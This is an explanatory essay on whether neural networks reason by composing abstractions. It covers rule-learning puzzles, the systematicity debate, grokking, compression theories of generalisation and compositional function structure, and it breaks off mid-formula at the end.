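# Do neural networks reason by composing abstractions, and how can we tell?

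## What is reasoning by composing abstractions, and what is the alternative?

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, learn by predicting the next piece of text across trillions of words, and they now solve many problems that people solve by reasoning. Researchers disagree about how they do it. A network might turn particular inputs into general concepts and combine those concepts to reach answers that were not in its training text. Or it might answer by matching a new problem to similar training text, and succeed because that text is so large that most problems resemble something in it.

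A small puzzle illustrates the difference. Someone reads "cat dog cat" and "sun pen sun" and has to complete "box key ...". The answer is "box", because the third word repeats the first, a pattern that psychologists write as ABA. If the examples were "cat dog dog" and "sun pen pen", the pattern would be ABB and the answer would be "key". *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested the open-source language model Llama3-70B on puzzles of this kind, using words drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The model got 95% of them right.

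The words are random so that the model cannot answer from habit. It could complete "bread and ..." that way, because "butter" so often follows in ordinary text, but the right word after "box key ..." is "box" after one pair of examples and "key" after the other. The examples also share no words with the unfinished line, so the model cannot look up what followed "key" last time. The only thing that carries over is the relation of which positions hold the same word. A model could still follow the instruction "copy the word two places back" without representing anything we would call A. But it would have to work out from the examples that it should copy from two places back rather than one, which requires checking whether words are the same, whatever the words are.

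The puzzle comes from a 1999 study in which Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of artificial speech. Some infants heard sentences like "ga ti ga" (ABA), and others heard sentences like "ga ti ti" (ABB). The researchers then played sentences made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and timed how long each infant looked towards the sound. Fifteen of sixteen looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar. They could not have relied on which syllable tends to follow which, because they had never heard the test syllables. But they could have told the patterns apart by noticing that only the ABB sentences contain a doubled syllable. A later experiment in the series therefore compared ABB with AAB, which both contain a doubled syllable, and all sixteen infants looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar.

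That finding is now in doubt. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, noted that extensions of the study had given mixed results and that nobody had reported an exact replication. In *ManyBabies 3*, thirty laboratories tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months, kept 650 after exclusions, and found strong evidence of no effect. This was a conceptual replication with a wider age range, so it does not strictly refute the original result, but it does make that result weak evidence about human minds. It does not affect the logic of the task, which researchers have borrowed for machines.

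### From lookup table to combined rules

An abstraction is an internal representation that stays the same across inputs that differ on the surface but play the same role. In the puzzle, it would be a network state that is similar for the last words of "cat dog cat" and "sun pen sun" but different for the last word of "dog cat cat", even though that word is also "cat". Composition means using the output of one learned operation as the input of another. The plain puzzle already requires some composition, because the network has to use the pattern it finds in the examples to choose the next word. In a harder version, the examples are "cat dog cats" and "sun pen suns", and "box key ..." should be completed with "boxes". A network that works this out needs more composition, because it has to find the word to repeat and then make it plural.

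Memorisation means storing particular training cases. Surface pattern matching is broader and includes any answer based on resemblance to training examples, without a representation of the rule behind them. It often relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in training but fails when conditions change. For example, checking for a doubled syllable is enough to tell ABA from ABB, but not AAB from ABB, because both of those contain one.

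There are intermediate cases between memorising answers and composing abstractions. A lookup table that holds "box key" with the answer "box" has no answer for "lamp fish". Suppose every training puzzle puts "cat", "sun" and "box" on the outside and "dog", "pen" and "key" in the middle. A network can learn which words go on the outside and solve any new pairing of an outside word with a middle word, but after ABA examples it will complete "key box ..." with "box", where the pattern calls for "key". It has generalised, and "outside word" is a category of sorts, but its rule is tied to familiar words. A rule over variables, such as "the third item is the same as the first", applies to any words. A network that also combines several such rules can solve kinds of puzzle that its training never contained.

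One model can be at several of these places at once. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, makes this point in *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2023), quoting earlier experimenters who concluded that memorisation and reasoning "can co-exist in a continuum". If that is right, we need to find out how widely a given network's rule applies and on which inputs it fails.

### Does composition need symbols?

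The argument is much older than language models. Classical cognitive science treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols, which are discrete units that can fill different places in a structure, as *x* does in an equation. Connectionism, which became popular in the 1980s, instead modelled the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted links, with no stored symbolic expressions.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued against connectionism from the fact that nobody who knows English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity. If people learned a language by memorising a huge phrase book, they could learn one of these sentences without the other, just as they can learn one word without another. But if the mind represents a sentence as a structure with parts (a noun phrase, a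 verb and another noun phrase), anyone who can represent one of the two sentences has everything needed to represent the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the argument from sentences to thoughts and concluded that mental representations must also have parts. They thought connectionist networks had no such parts and could at best be the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued from productivity. People can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, they said, and a system with finite means could do this only by building expressions out of parts. Connectionists denied that human capacities are unlimited. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore rested their case on systematicity, which was harder to deny.

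Marcus made a related criticism, and Yang and colleagues cite his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), among other works, for the hypothesis that human-like abstraction requires innate machinery for processing symbols. The 1999 infant paper already contains the main technical argument behind the criticism. The simple recurrent network, a standard model of the time, adjusts its weights for each word separately, so what it learns about "ga" doesn't carry over to "wo", and it can learn the pattern only for words it has trained on.

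*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) sorts the replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn into two kinds. Some critics built specialised networks to show that networks can be more systematic than the argument allows, and others pointed out that people are less systematic than it assumes. Marcus's infant experiments also prompted a network model. *Artificial grammar learning by infants* describes simulations that reproduce the infants' looking times from low-level perception, without algebraic rules. The network-builders faced a dilemma. If they put structured representations into a network, their opponents could call it a mere implementation of a symbol system, but if they left the structure out, it was hard to show that the network was systematic. By the time of *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), connectionists had proposed at least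 five models in response, and it was still generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge.

The cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen argues against human systematicity in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026). Adults who have just learned something new may follow the systematic pattern only 70 to 90% of the time, and in his own experiment, people who had worked through examples from group theory were near chance when they had to infer the general formal rules. On his view, symbol manipulation is a skill that people acquire with effort, mostly by writing symbols down, and then internalise imperfectly. This is persuasive about mathematics but less relevant to Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example, since hardly anyone has trouble understanding "the girl loves John".

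Meanwhile the networks have changed. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, generates have a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shares. A phrase book could not do that, although a new structure can also come from a mistake. More direct evidence comes from looking at the vectors, the lists of numbers in which a network holds information. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding up one vector per word, "dogs chase cats" would get exactly the same sum. One of the connectionist answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn, Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation of 1990, avoids this by giving each word a vector *f* (the filler) and each position in the sentence a vector *r* (the role). It multiplies each filler with its role and adds up the results:

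representation = *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Here ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. *W* and *b* only rescale, reshape and shift the total. Binding "cats" to the subject role gives a different result from binding it to the object role.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) fitted this equation to the internal vectors of seven large language models, none of which was designed to work this way. When they replaced the models' own vectors with the equation's output, behaviour stayed largely the same. They also edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's, and the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

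Both camps can claim this result, though which one gets the credit does not much matter to whether a network composes abstractions. Fodor and Pylyshyn always allowed that a network might implement a symbol system, and here one apparently does, at least approximately. A connectionist will answer that the structure was learned and did not have to be there from the start. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbols describe the problem a mind or a network has to solve, and that the network describes how it approximates a solution.

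### Chollet's two kinds of abstraction

François Chollet sets a different standard in the *Future of AI* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), where he defines intelligence as extracting reusable abstractions from experience and recombining them on the spot to model new situations, and doing both efficiently. He compares the world to a kaleidoscope, in which a few glass beads produce endless patterns. He also created ARC-AGI, a series of grid puzzles that, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), measures generalisation from a few examples on novel tasks.

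Reasoning by composing abstractions depends mostly on recombination. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024), Chollet accepted that finding a stored template, filling in new values and running it can be called reasoning. But he was looking for the ability to build a new program from pieces of old ones when no stored template fits. By that standard, a model that had seen thousands of ABA puzzles and stored the template could have a perfect rule over variables for them and still be showing only skill.

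Chollet also distinguishes two ways of arriving at an abstraction. Value-centric abstraction compares things by distance. For example, someone who has seen enough beetles averages them into a few prototypes and assigns each new beetle to the nearest. This is continuous and approximate, and it needs a lot of experience. Program-centric abstraction matches structure exactly, as a programmer does on noticing that two functions do the same job under different names, and it can work from as few as two instances. The two give different answers on the ABA puzzle. "Cat dog dog" is much closer to "cat dog cat" in its words than "sun pen sun" is, but only "sun pen sun" has the same structure.

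Chollet thinks deep learning is very good at value-centric abstraction and has almost no capacity for program-centric abstraction, though he grants that the boundary between the two is gradual. Later results support his distinction better than they support his judgment of deep learning. Llama3-70B handles ABA well, although Chollet could reply that it is retrieving a template. He also says that OpenAI's o3, a model that does extra reasoning while it works on a problem, shows signs of genuine fluid intelligence. Lampinen recounts that a language model has since found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for almost ninety years. No template in the training data contained that answer, but only examining the model's internals could settle how it represented the problem.

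### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model keeps a vector at each token's position, called the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in the smallest version of GPT-2. Each layer in turn (that model has 12) takes the vector at a position and adds something to it. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from some positions to others, so a head at the last word of "cat dog cat" can bring in information from the earlier "cat". The rest of the layer processes each position separately. The model computes the probability of each possible next token from the final vector at the last position.

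The model's vectors hold whatever it picks up about ABA from the two examples for the length of the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the network's weights.

Researchers often use three methods to study these internals. Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. If copying the activity at the last word of "dog cat cat" into the same position in "cat dog cat" changes the answer from "box" to "key", that activity must carry the pattern, because the last word is "cat" in both. Ablation switches a component off, or replaces its output with an average, to see whether the model can perform the task without it. Representational similarity analysis measures how similarly a component represents different inputs and compares the result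 with what a hypothesis predicts, for instance that the component groups words by role regardless of which words they are.

### Right answers, representations and causes

With these tools, researchers can split the question of whether a model reasons by composing abstractions into three that they can test separately: whether the model gets new cases right, whether it holds an abstract representation, and whether that representation causes the answer. For Llama3-70B on the ABA puzzle, Yang and colleagues answer yes to all three and trace the computation to a circuit of attention heads.

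The answers may not agree. A network whose rule is tied to familiar words will get new cases right as long as those words keep their usual places. The failure appears only on out-of-distribution cases, meaning cases drawn from conditions that differ systematically from those of the training data. A network can also contain a representation it doesn't use. A similarity analysis would still detect that representation, so an intervention is needed to find out whether the network uses it.

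Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found a clear case where accuracy and a test of internal representations disagree. They trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB puzzles, varying the number of different words in the training data, and examined each network when its accuracy on new puzzles first reached 95%. For each pattern, they averaged the residual-stream activity at the third word across many puzzles. They then subtracted one pattern's average, added the other's, and counted how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer. Networks trained on 500 or more words switched nearly every time. The network trained on 100 words switched in 5% of cases, although it solved new puzzles about as well. It may have held the pattern in another form or at another position, which this swap would miss, but it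 was not using the representation that the others used.

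## Why would training to predict produce abstractions?

Li and Webb trained networks only to produce the right word, yet the networks that saw at least 500 different words learned to represent the pattern that determined which word was right. The usual explanation is that predicting well is a form of compression, and an abstraction compresses well because one rule can replace many stored cases.

Imagine that a sender has to transmit the answers to *N* questions, and that the receiver already has the questions. If both have the same predictive model, they can use a code in which an answer that the model gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. An answer with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, one with a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. Better predictions therefore make a shorter message. But the receiver also needs the model,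 which takes bits too. The total is the description length:

description length = bits for the model + bits for the answers, given the model

The minimum description length principle recommends whichever model makes this total smallest.

A language model's standard training loss is the average of −log *p* over its training text, so training directly reduces the second term, but the first term doesn't appear in the loss. The argument therefore works only if there is some other reason to think training also keeps the model short, and most of the dispute is about whether there is one.

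If training favors solutions that take fewer bits to describe, a network should learn abstractions once it has enough examples. A table of ABA puzzles needs a new entry for every pair of words, but the rule "the third word repeats the first" takes the same number of bits for ten pairs as for ten million.

### When a rule becomes worth its cost

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out when the best model changes. They split the bits for the answers into two parts. Some bits pay for noise, which no model can predict. The rest are excess bits, which a model wastes because its probabilities differ from the true ones. (The average excess is a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) Noise costs every model the same, so it drops out of the comparison, and the best model is the one that minimises

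*L* + *N* × *D*

where *L* is the number of bits needed to state the model, *D* is its average excess per example, and *N* is the number of examples. Only the second part grows with the data.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while a rule takes 1,000 bits to state and wastes 0.05 bits per example. With 500 examples, the shortcut uses 350 bits in total and the rule uses 1,025. With 10,000 examples, the shortcut uses 5,100 bits and the rule uses 1,500. The totals are equal at *N* = 900 / 0.45 = 2,000 examples, where the 0.45 bits the rule saves on each example add up to the 900 extra bits it takes to state.

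If the answers are noiseless and split evenly between yes and no, memorising them takes one bit each, which is fewer bits in total than the shortcut needs for up to 200 examples. So the best compressor would memorise the answers at first, use the shortcut between 200 and 2,000 examples, and use the rule after that. A better shortcut would delay the switch to the rule. If the shortcut wasted only 0.14 bits per example, the rule would not save bits overall until *N* = 10,000.

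### Coloured digits

To find out whether real networks switch in this way, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether the handwritten digit in a picture was 5 or higher. The shape of the digit determined the answer, but the pictures also contained other cues. Each picture came from one of two "environments". In the first, low digits were green and high digits red, and in the second the colours were reversed. In some experiments, the pictures also had a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the edge, and each environment had its own set of watermark patterns.

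In one condition, the pictures had no watermark, and three quarters of them came from the same environment. Colour alone therefore gave the right answer 75% of the time, while shape always did. The theory predicts that a network will use colour as a simple shortcut until there is enough data to justify learning shapes.

In the other condition the two environments were equally common, which made colour useless on its own. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could give the right answer at most 85% of the time. A network could do better by learning which of 100 watermark patterns belonged to which environment and using the environment to interpret the colour. That gives the right answer every time in training but fails on pictures from a new environment. The theory predicts a network will start with shape and abandon it once there is enough data.

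The predictions require a value for *L*, the number of bits needed to describe a model, but nobody can compute the shortest description of a neural network. The researchers therefore estimated *L* by prequential coding. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender transmits a block of answers, both train the network on that block, and the sender uses the improved network to encode the next block. The receiver ends up with the trained network without being sent its weights. The estimate of *L* is the total number of bits sent minus the number the final network would have needed to encode the same answers. A cue is therefore "simple" if a network can learn it from few examples. To isolate each cue, the researchers trained networks on copies of the data in which they had shuffled all the other cues.

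They then trained new networks on the full pictures with different amounts of data, and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled one cue across the test pictures. The networks switched cues in the predicted order, and the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all settings. Making colour less reliable made the networks switch to shape earlier, and adding watermark patterns delayed the switch away from shape. The main discrepancy was that the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

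This is good evidence that the trade-off predicts which cue a network will use. It is weaker evidence that training favors short descriptions, because the researchers measured simplicity by how fast the same kind of network learns. We would expect much the same result if networks simply used whatever they learned fastest until they could learn something more accurate. The networks were also very small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the theory compared only models that relied on separate cues.

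The watermark condition shows that more data does not always lead to the right abstraction. When the network has enough data to rule out a shortcut, but not enough to make environment-specific cues worthwhile, it uses the cue that will still work elsewhere. Further data of the same kind makes it worse in new conditions. The watermark solution is also arguably the more compositional of the two, since it uses one inferred fact (the environment) to interpret another (the colour).

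### From memorised answers to a rule

Marty and colleagues trained different networks on different amounts of data. In grokking, a single network goes from memorised answers to a general rule while its data stay the same. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered this in small transformers trained to fill in the gaps in tables of modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 100 + 20 = 7 modulo 113. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97, the network trained on half the table and got nearly all of it right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing for about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to get nearly everything right.

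Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible additions modulo 113, and it generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data. It had learned to turn addition into rotation:

1. The network places each number on a circle. The number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. If *k* is 1, the circle is a clock face with 113 marks.
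2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles to get the sine and cosine of their sum, using identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*). Adding *b* has become a turn by the angle *wb*, and the wrapping around happens by itself.
3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct.

On a clock face with 113 marks, though, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles with different values of *k*. These scores all reach their maximum at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

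When the researchers removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies, it did slightly better than before. So the network computes its answers this way. The computation is abstract, because 3 + 4 and 112 + 8 lead to the same point on each circle, and compositional, because each step works on the result of the one before. But the network's rule covers only the 113 symbols it has placed on the circles, and it would have no position for a new one.

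The sudden jump in accuracy was also misleading, because it hid gradual learning. Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorises the answers, then gradually builds the rotation circuit while its test accuracy is still poor. Test accuracy shoots up when the network finally loses the memorised answers. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) supports this account. In networks that added modulo 31, the circuit became concentrated during the long delay rather than later.

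### Why the rule replaces the memorised answers

Weight decay is one reason a network can keep changing after it already gets its training examples right. This common technique shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which amounts to adding a penalty for large weights to the loss. That penalty could supply the missing first term of the description length.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), by Tiberiu Musat, gives a very small example. A model multiplies each of three numbers by its own weight and adds the results. Its only training example is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which it gets right with any weights that sum to 3. The weights (3, 0, 0) fit, but they would give 6 for 2 + 5 + 1. The weights (1, 1, 1) would correctly give 8, and they are also smaller, with squares that sum to 3 instead of 9. Training with weight decay first finds weights that fit, then moves slowly through others that fit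 until it gets close to (1, 1, 1).

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gave a similar explanation for full networks. They supposed that a network contains a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, each able to fit the training data. One circuit is more efficient than another if it gives the right answers equally high scores with smaller weights. On their account, grokking happens because the network learns the memorising circuit first, and weight decay then gradually shifts it towards the generalising circuit, which is more efficient but slower to learn.

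This led to the prediction that memorising and generalising circuits would be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for each extra example it stores, while a generalising circuit already handles new examples without changing. This is the same crossover as in the worked example, but measured by the size of the weights instead of bits.

Varma and colleagues tested the account in four ways, mostly on addition modulo 113. They first trained networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and found that larger datasets did require larger weights to produce the same scores. In networks that had learned the rotation method, dataset size did not affect the weights required.

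They then took networks that had learned the whole table and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell sharply to almost zero, even though the networks were seeing only examples they had already learned. They called this ungrokking. Third, they varied the strength of weight decay and found, as predicted, that the size at which ungrokking began did not change.

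Finally, the researchers looked for networks stuck between the two circuits. They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, and at least six ended with middling test accuracy. This is the weakest of the four results, because the theory allowed for such networks but didn't require them, and the researchers suspected that many of the six would have generalised fully with longer training.

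Ungrokking is the most impressive result because the theory predicted roughly where to find it before anyone had reported it. It also shows that a network can learn the right rule and then lose it through further training on correct examples.

### What later work changed

This account did not explain why networks can also grok without weight decay, as one did in Power and colleagues' best-known run. Varma and colleagues acknowledged this gap. They suggested, but did not test, that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, might also tend to produce efficient circuits, much as weight decay does.

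*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) argues that neither weight decay nor shrinking weights can be the main cause of grokking. But its networks without weight decay generalised only when they learned from the output probabilities of another network that had already grokked a similar task. Without this help, they had not generalised after 15,000 passes through the training data. This is consistent with weight decay being one of several things that can push a network towards the general solution. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) points to a clearer counterexample, in which Kumar and colleagues trained a network on modular addition without weight decay and its weights grew as it generalised.

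Singh and colleagues also report that no network trained without a teacher on 25% of the data or less generalised, and they take this to be the critical dataset size. The networks more likely failed because training stopped too soon, after 30,000 passes. Varma and colleagues trained on only 12 to 16% of the table, and many of their networks did generalise, some after millions of passes.

With weight decay, the connection between grokking and weight size has held up well. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that networks with the same set-up grok when the overall size of their weights falls to about the same value, within a few percent. At one strength of weight decay, changing the learning rate tenfold made grokking up to seven times slower but left that value at about 49. But the value rose to 63 with weaker weight decay, and it was higher for larger tables.

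In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found that small transformers often generalised without a delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise their training data. For each size of network, they measured how long it took to memorise random answers and how long it took to generalise on modular division. Larger networks did both faster, but their memorisation sped up more. Grokking began at around the size where memorisation became faster than generalisation. Across ten versions of the task, the sizes predicted from this crossover had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the observed sizes, although the predictions were typically about 48% too high.

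This fits Varma and colleagues' account, which required the generalising circuit to be slower to learn but did not explain why. It also means grokking is a special case. The long delay makes the change from memorised answers to a rule easy to see, but a network can learn the rule without that delay.

### Does compression imply generalisation?

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the most direct argument that it does. They use prequential coding, as Marty and colleagues did. They take the bits spent on the training answers during training and subtract the bits the final network would need for the same answers. They prove that, on average, this difference is at least as large as the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights, given the training method. They also prove that networks with short descriptions cannot do much worse on test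 data than on training data. In 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the difference correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance.

Both parts of this result are less decisive than they look. The proof assumes that the training answers remain quite uncertain even when the final weights are known. This assumption fails if a network has memorised so strongly that the answers can be recovered from its weights, so the theorem excludes one of the cases we most wanted to understand. The researchers also cannot check the assumption directly. The correlation is weak evidence because the network encodes each block of answers before training on it. The measure therefore largely reflects how badly the network predicts new examples, which we would expect to correlate with how badly it predicts other new examples.

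The proof also assumes that the test data come from the same pool as the training data. A network that has learned the watermarks generalises well to such data. Compression may therefore explain why networks do well on new cases of a familiar kind, but it does not imply that what they have learned will still work when conditions change.

A more basic objection is that "short" has no meaning until we choose a language. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a function that takes a number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. Suppose we see that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would say that it turns 0 into 0, because it seems to return whatever it gets. But *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9 (modulo 19) fits the same three observations and turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion functions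 (19¹⁶) fit the observations, and exactly as many of them turn 0 into 9 as turn 0 into 0.

The function *f*(*x*) = *x* is simpler than the cubic in our notation, but someone could design a notation in which the cubic is shorter. Any preference among models can become a preference for short descriptions if we assign the shortest codes to the models we like. Experience with earlier problems doesn't settle the matter either, because we would need some prior preference to decide what to infer from those problems about the next one. Likewise, the preference for small weights would have led the model with three weights to the wrong answer if the true rule had been "three times the first number".

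Ebtekar and colleagues nevertheless defend a preference for short programs, provided that we measure length relative to the information a learner already has. They prove that a predictor can beat an ideal learner with this preference only to the extent that the predictor's code already contains additional information about the data. Other philosophers and theorists dispute whether short programs deserve this preference. We don't need to settle this dispute here. Compression leads to generalisation only if the learner's language suits the world, and we have to find out by experiment whether this is true of neural networks.

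### Is gradient descent an optimal compressor?

Even if the shortest description is the one we want, training may not find it. The Kolmogorov complexity *K* of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that, for networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and store their weights with fixed precision, the minimum total size of the weights needed to compute a function grows in proportion to *K* / log₂ *K*. With a suitable strength of weight decay, the best possible solution to the training problem therefore compresses about as well as anything could. But the theorem doesn't establish whether training reaches that solution.

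Training to predict doesn't always produce abstractions. Power and colleagues trained networks on the operation *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* (modulo 97), and the networks never generalised within the training time, even when given 95% of the operation's table. The networks memorised thousands of entries instead of learning a formula a few symbols long.

Song and Ye provide a more favourable example. For several tasks, the smallest networks that mastered modular division had slightly fewer parameters than they would have needed to memorise the training data, so they had certainly compressed something. The number of parameters is only an upper limit on how much information a network uses, but this result is no evidence that training found anything close to the shortest program, which would fit on one line.

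Perhaps training tends towards short descriptions only because it tends to learn simple things quickly. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, finds that networks learn simpler and more structured mappings faster, and explains this by how training on one example changes the answers to others. That would explain the coloured digits without assuming that networks minimise description length. But networks don't always learn the simpler solution first. In grokking, a network learns the less efficient solution first, and whether this happens depends on the network's size. Gradient descent seems to be a rough compressor whose results depend on the network, the training settings and the length of training.

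### Is the shortest description the one a person would choose?

The network adds two numbers modulo 113 by computing cosines at five frequencies. A person would usually add them and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. But a person already knows the order of the numbers, while the network had to learn how 113 arbitrary symbols were related. Its solution is a proper abstraction of addition, which mathematicians recognised easily enough, but we couldn't have assumed in advance that it would learn the method people use.

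Networks trained on modular addition don't all learn the same circuit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that fully connected networks use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers use far fewer, and that changing the training settings can produce different circuits. The paper argues that these circuits are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If so, the networks are alike only at a level of description above the individual circuit, which makes it harder to say in general whether two networks, or a network and a person, have the same abstraction.

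The difference between the network's solution and ours matters more with the coloured digits. People would ignore the column of pixels because they know what digits are and that a mark at the edge of a picture has nothing to do with how large a number is. The training data contains none of this knowledge, and based on the data alone, the watermarks are worth learning once there are enough pictures.

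Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the shortest way to send someone *Hamlet* depends on what they already have. The title is enough if they have a copy on the shelf, but otherwise you might have to send the whole text. Similarly, "look at the shape" is a very short instruction for someone who can already read digits, but a long one for a network that starts from random weights. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data helps because the network has then already learned part of the more robust solution, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a large language model may need far fewer examples to reach a human-like abstraction than these small networks did, and the point at which it switches to that abstraction will depend on what it has already learned.

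## Why would a network combine abstractions instead of learning each case?

Suppose a network has to learn a function of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50, and the answer is also one of those 50 tokens. If the network learns each case separately, it needs a table with 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 entries. But the function might factor into two steps, where *h* turns the first two tokens into an intermediate token and *g* combines that with the third:

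*f*(*a*, *b*, *c*) = *g*(*h*(*a*, *b*), *c*)

Each step needs a table of only 2,500 entries, so 5,000 entries are enough for the whole function, a 25-fold reduction. The reduction grows quickly with the number of tokens. A table for ten tokens needs about 98 quadrillion entries, but if the function factors into nine steps of this kind, 22,500 are enough. Smaller tables also have a shorter description length, so any pressure towards short descriptions favours composing steps.

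The saving depends on the task factoring, and almost no functions factor, because there are 50¹²⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible functions of three tokens but only 50⁵⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill in the two small tables. The network also needs enough layers to compute *h* before *g*, since *g* takes the output of *h* as an input.

Counting entries also leaves out the difficulty of learning the intermediate step. The training examples contain *a*, *b*, *c* and the answer, but not the intermediate token, so the network has to learn that this step exists and which pairs of tokens lead to the same result.

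### Do real tasks factor?

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a very general answer, building on earlier work by their co-author Tomaso Poggio. They call a function of *d* variables compositionally sparse if it is a composition of smaller functions that each take at most a small, fixed number of inputs. The number of smaller functions can grow at most polynomially with *d* (like *d*², not 2*ᵈ*). They prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time has this property, because a circuit of logic gates can do any such calculation with polynomially many gates and only a few inputs to each.

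A deep network can approximate a compositionally sparse function with far fewer parameters than a shallow one. For a function of *d* variables and an error of at most ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε⁻ᵈ parameters, while a deep network whose connections match the function's structure needs on the order of *d*ε⁻². With ten variables and an error of 0.1, that is 10 billion parameters against 1,000, ignoring constants.

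The theorem covers so many functions that it tells us little about concepts. A logic gate is not a concept, and a network could break a calculation into thousands of steps that no person would recognise. The definition limits how many inputs each function has, but it doesn't require that there be few functions. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) objects that some physical problems don't factor at all. In its example, a mass moves under the gravity of several others, and its path does not depend on a few functions of a few inputs each. But a simulation can compute the path by moving the masses forward in small time steps and adding up the pull between each pair, and each of those operations has few inputs. The example does show that a compositionally sparse function can lack a short chain of steps.

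The theorem is also about what a network can represent, which may differ from what it can learn. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich and colleagues that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. We should expect this if ciphers work, because a cipher is easy to compute with the key, but examples of its output should not reveal the key. Learning becomes much easier if the training data also contain the results of the intermediate steps. Written-out reasoning contains these results, which may be part of why a network learns so much from predicting text.

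### Learning which parts are interchangeable

When the intermediate results are missing, a network needs some other clue to them. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) studied where that clue could come from in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. They invented a family of tasks, the Random Hierarchy Model, in which a class label generates the input through *L* levels of rules. A picture of a person has a similar hierarchy: it might include a face, which consists of eyes, a nose and a mouth, which in turn consist of edges. At each level, a feature can be replaced by any of *m* different groups of *s* lower-level features, which the researchers call synonyms. They choose the rules at random, except that no group can stand for two different features. The network sees only the lowest-level features and has to name the class.

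Take eight classes, eight features at each level, eight synonyms per feature, groups of two, and three levels. Each input is a string of eight features, and there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Deep networks needed about

*P*\* ≈ *n* × *mᴸ*

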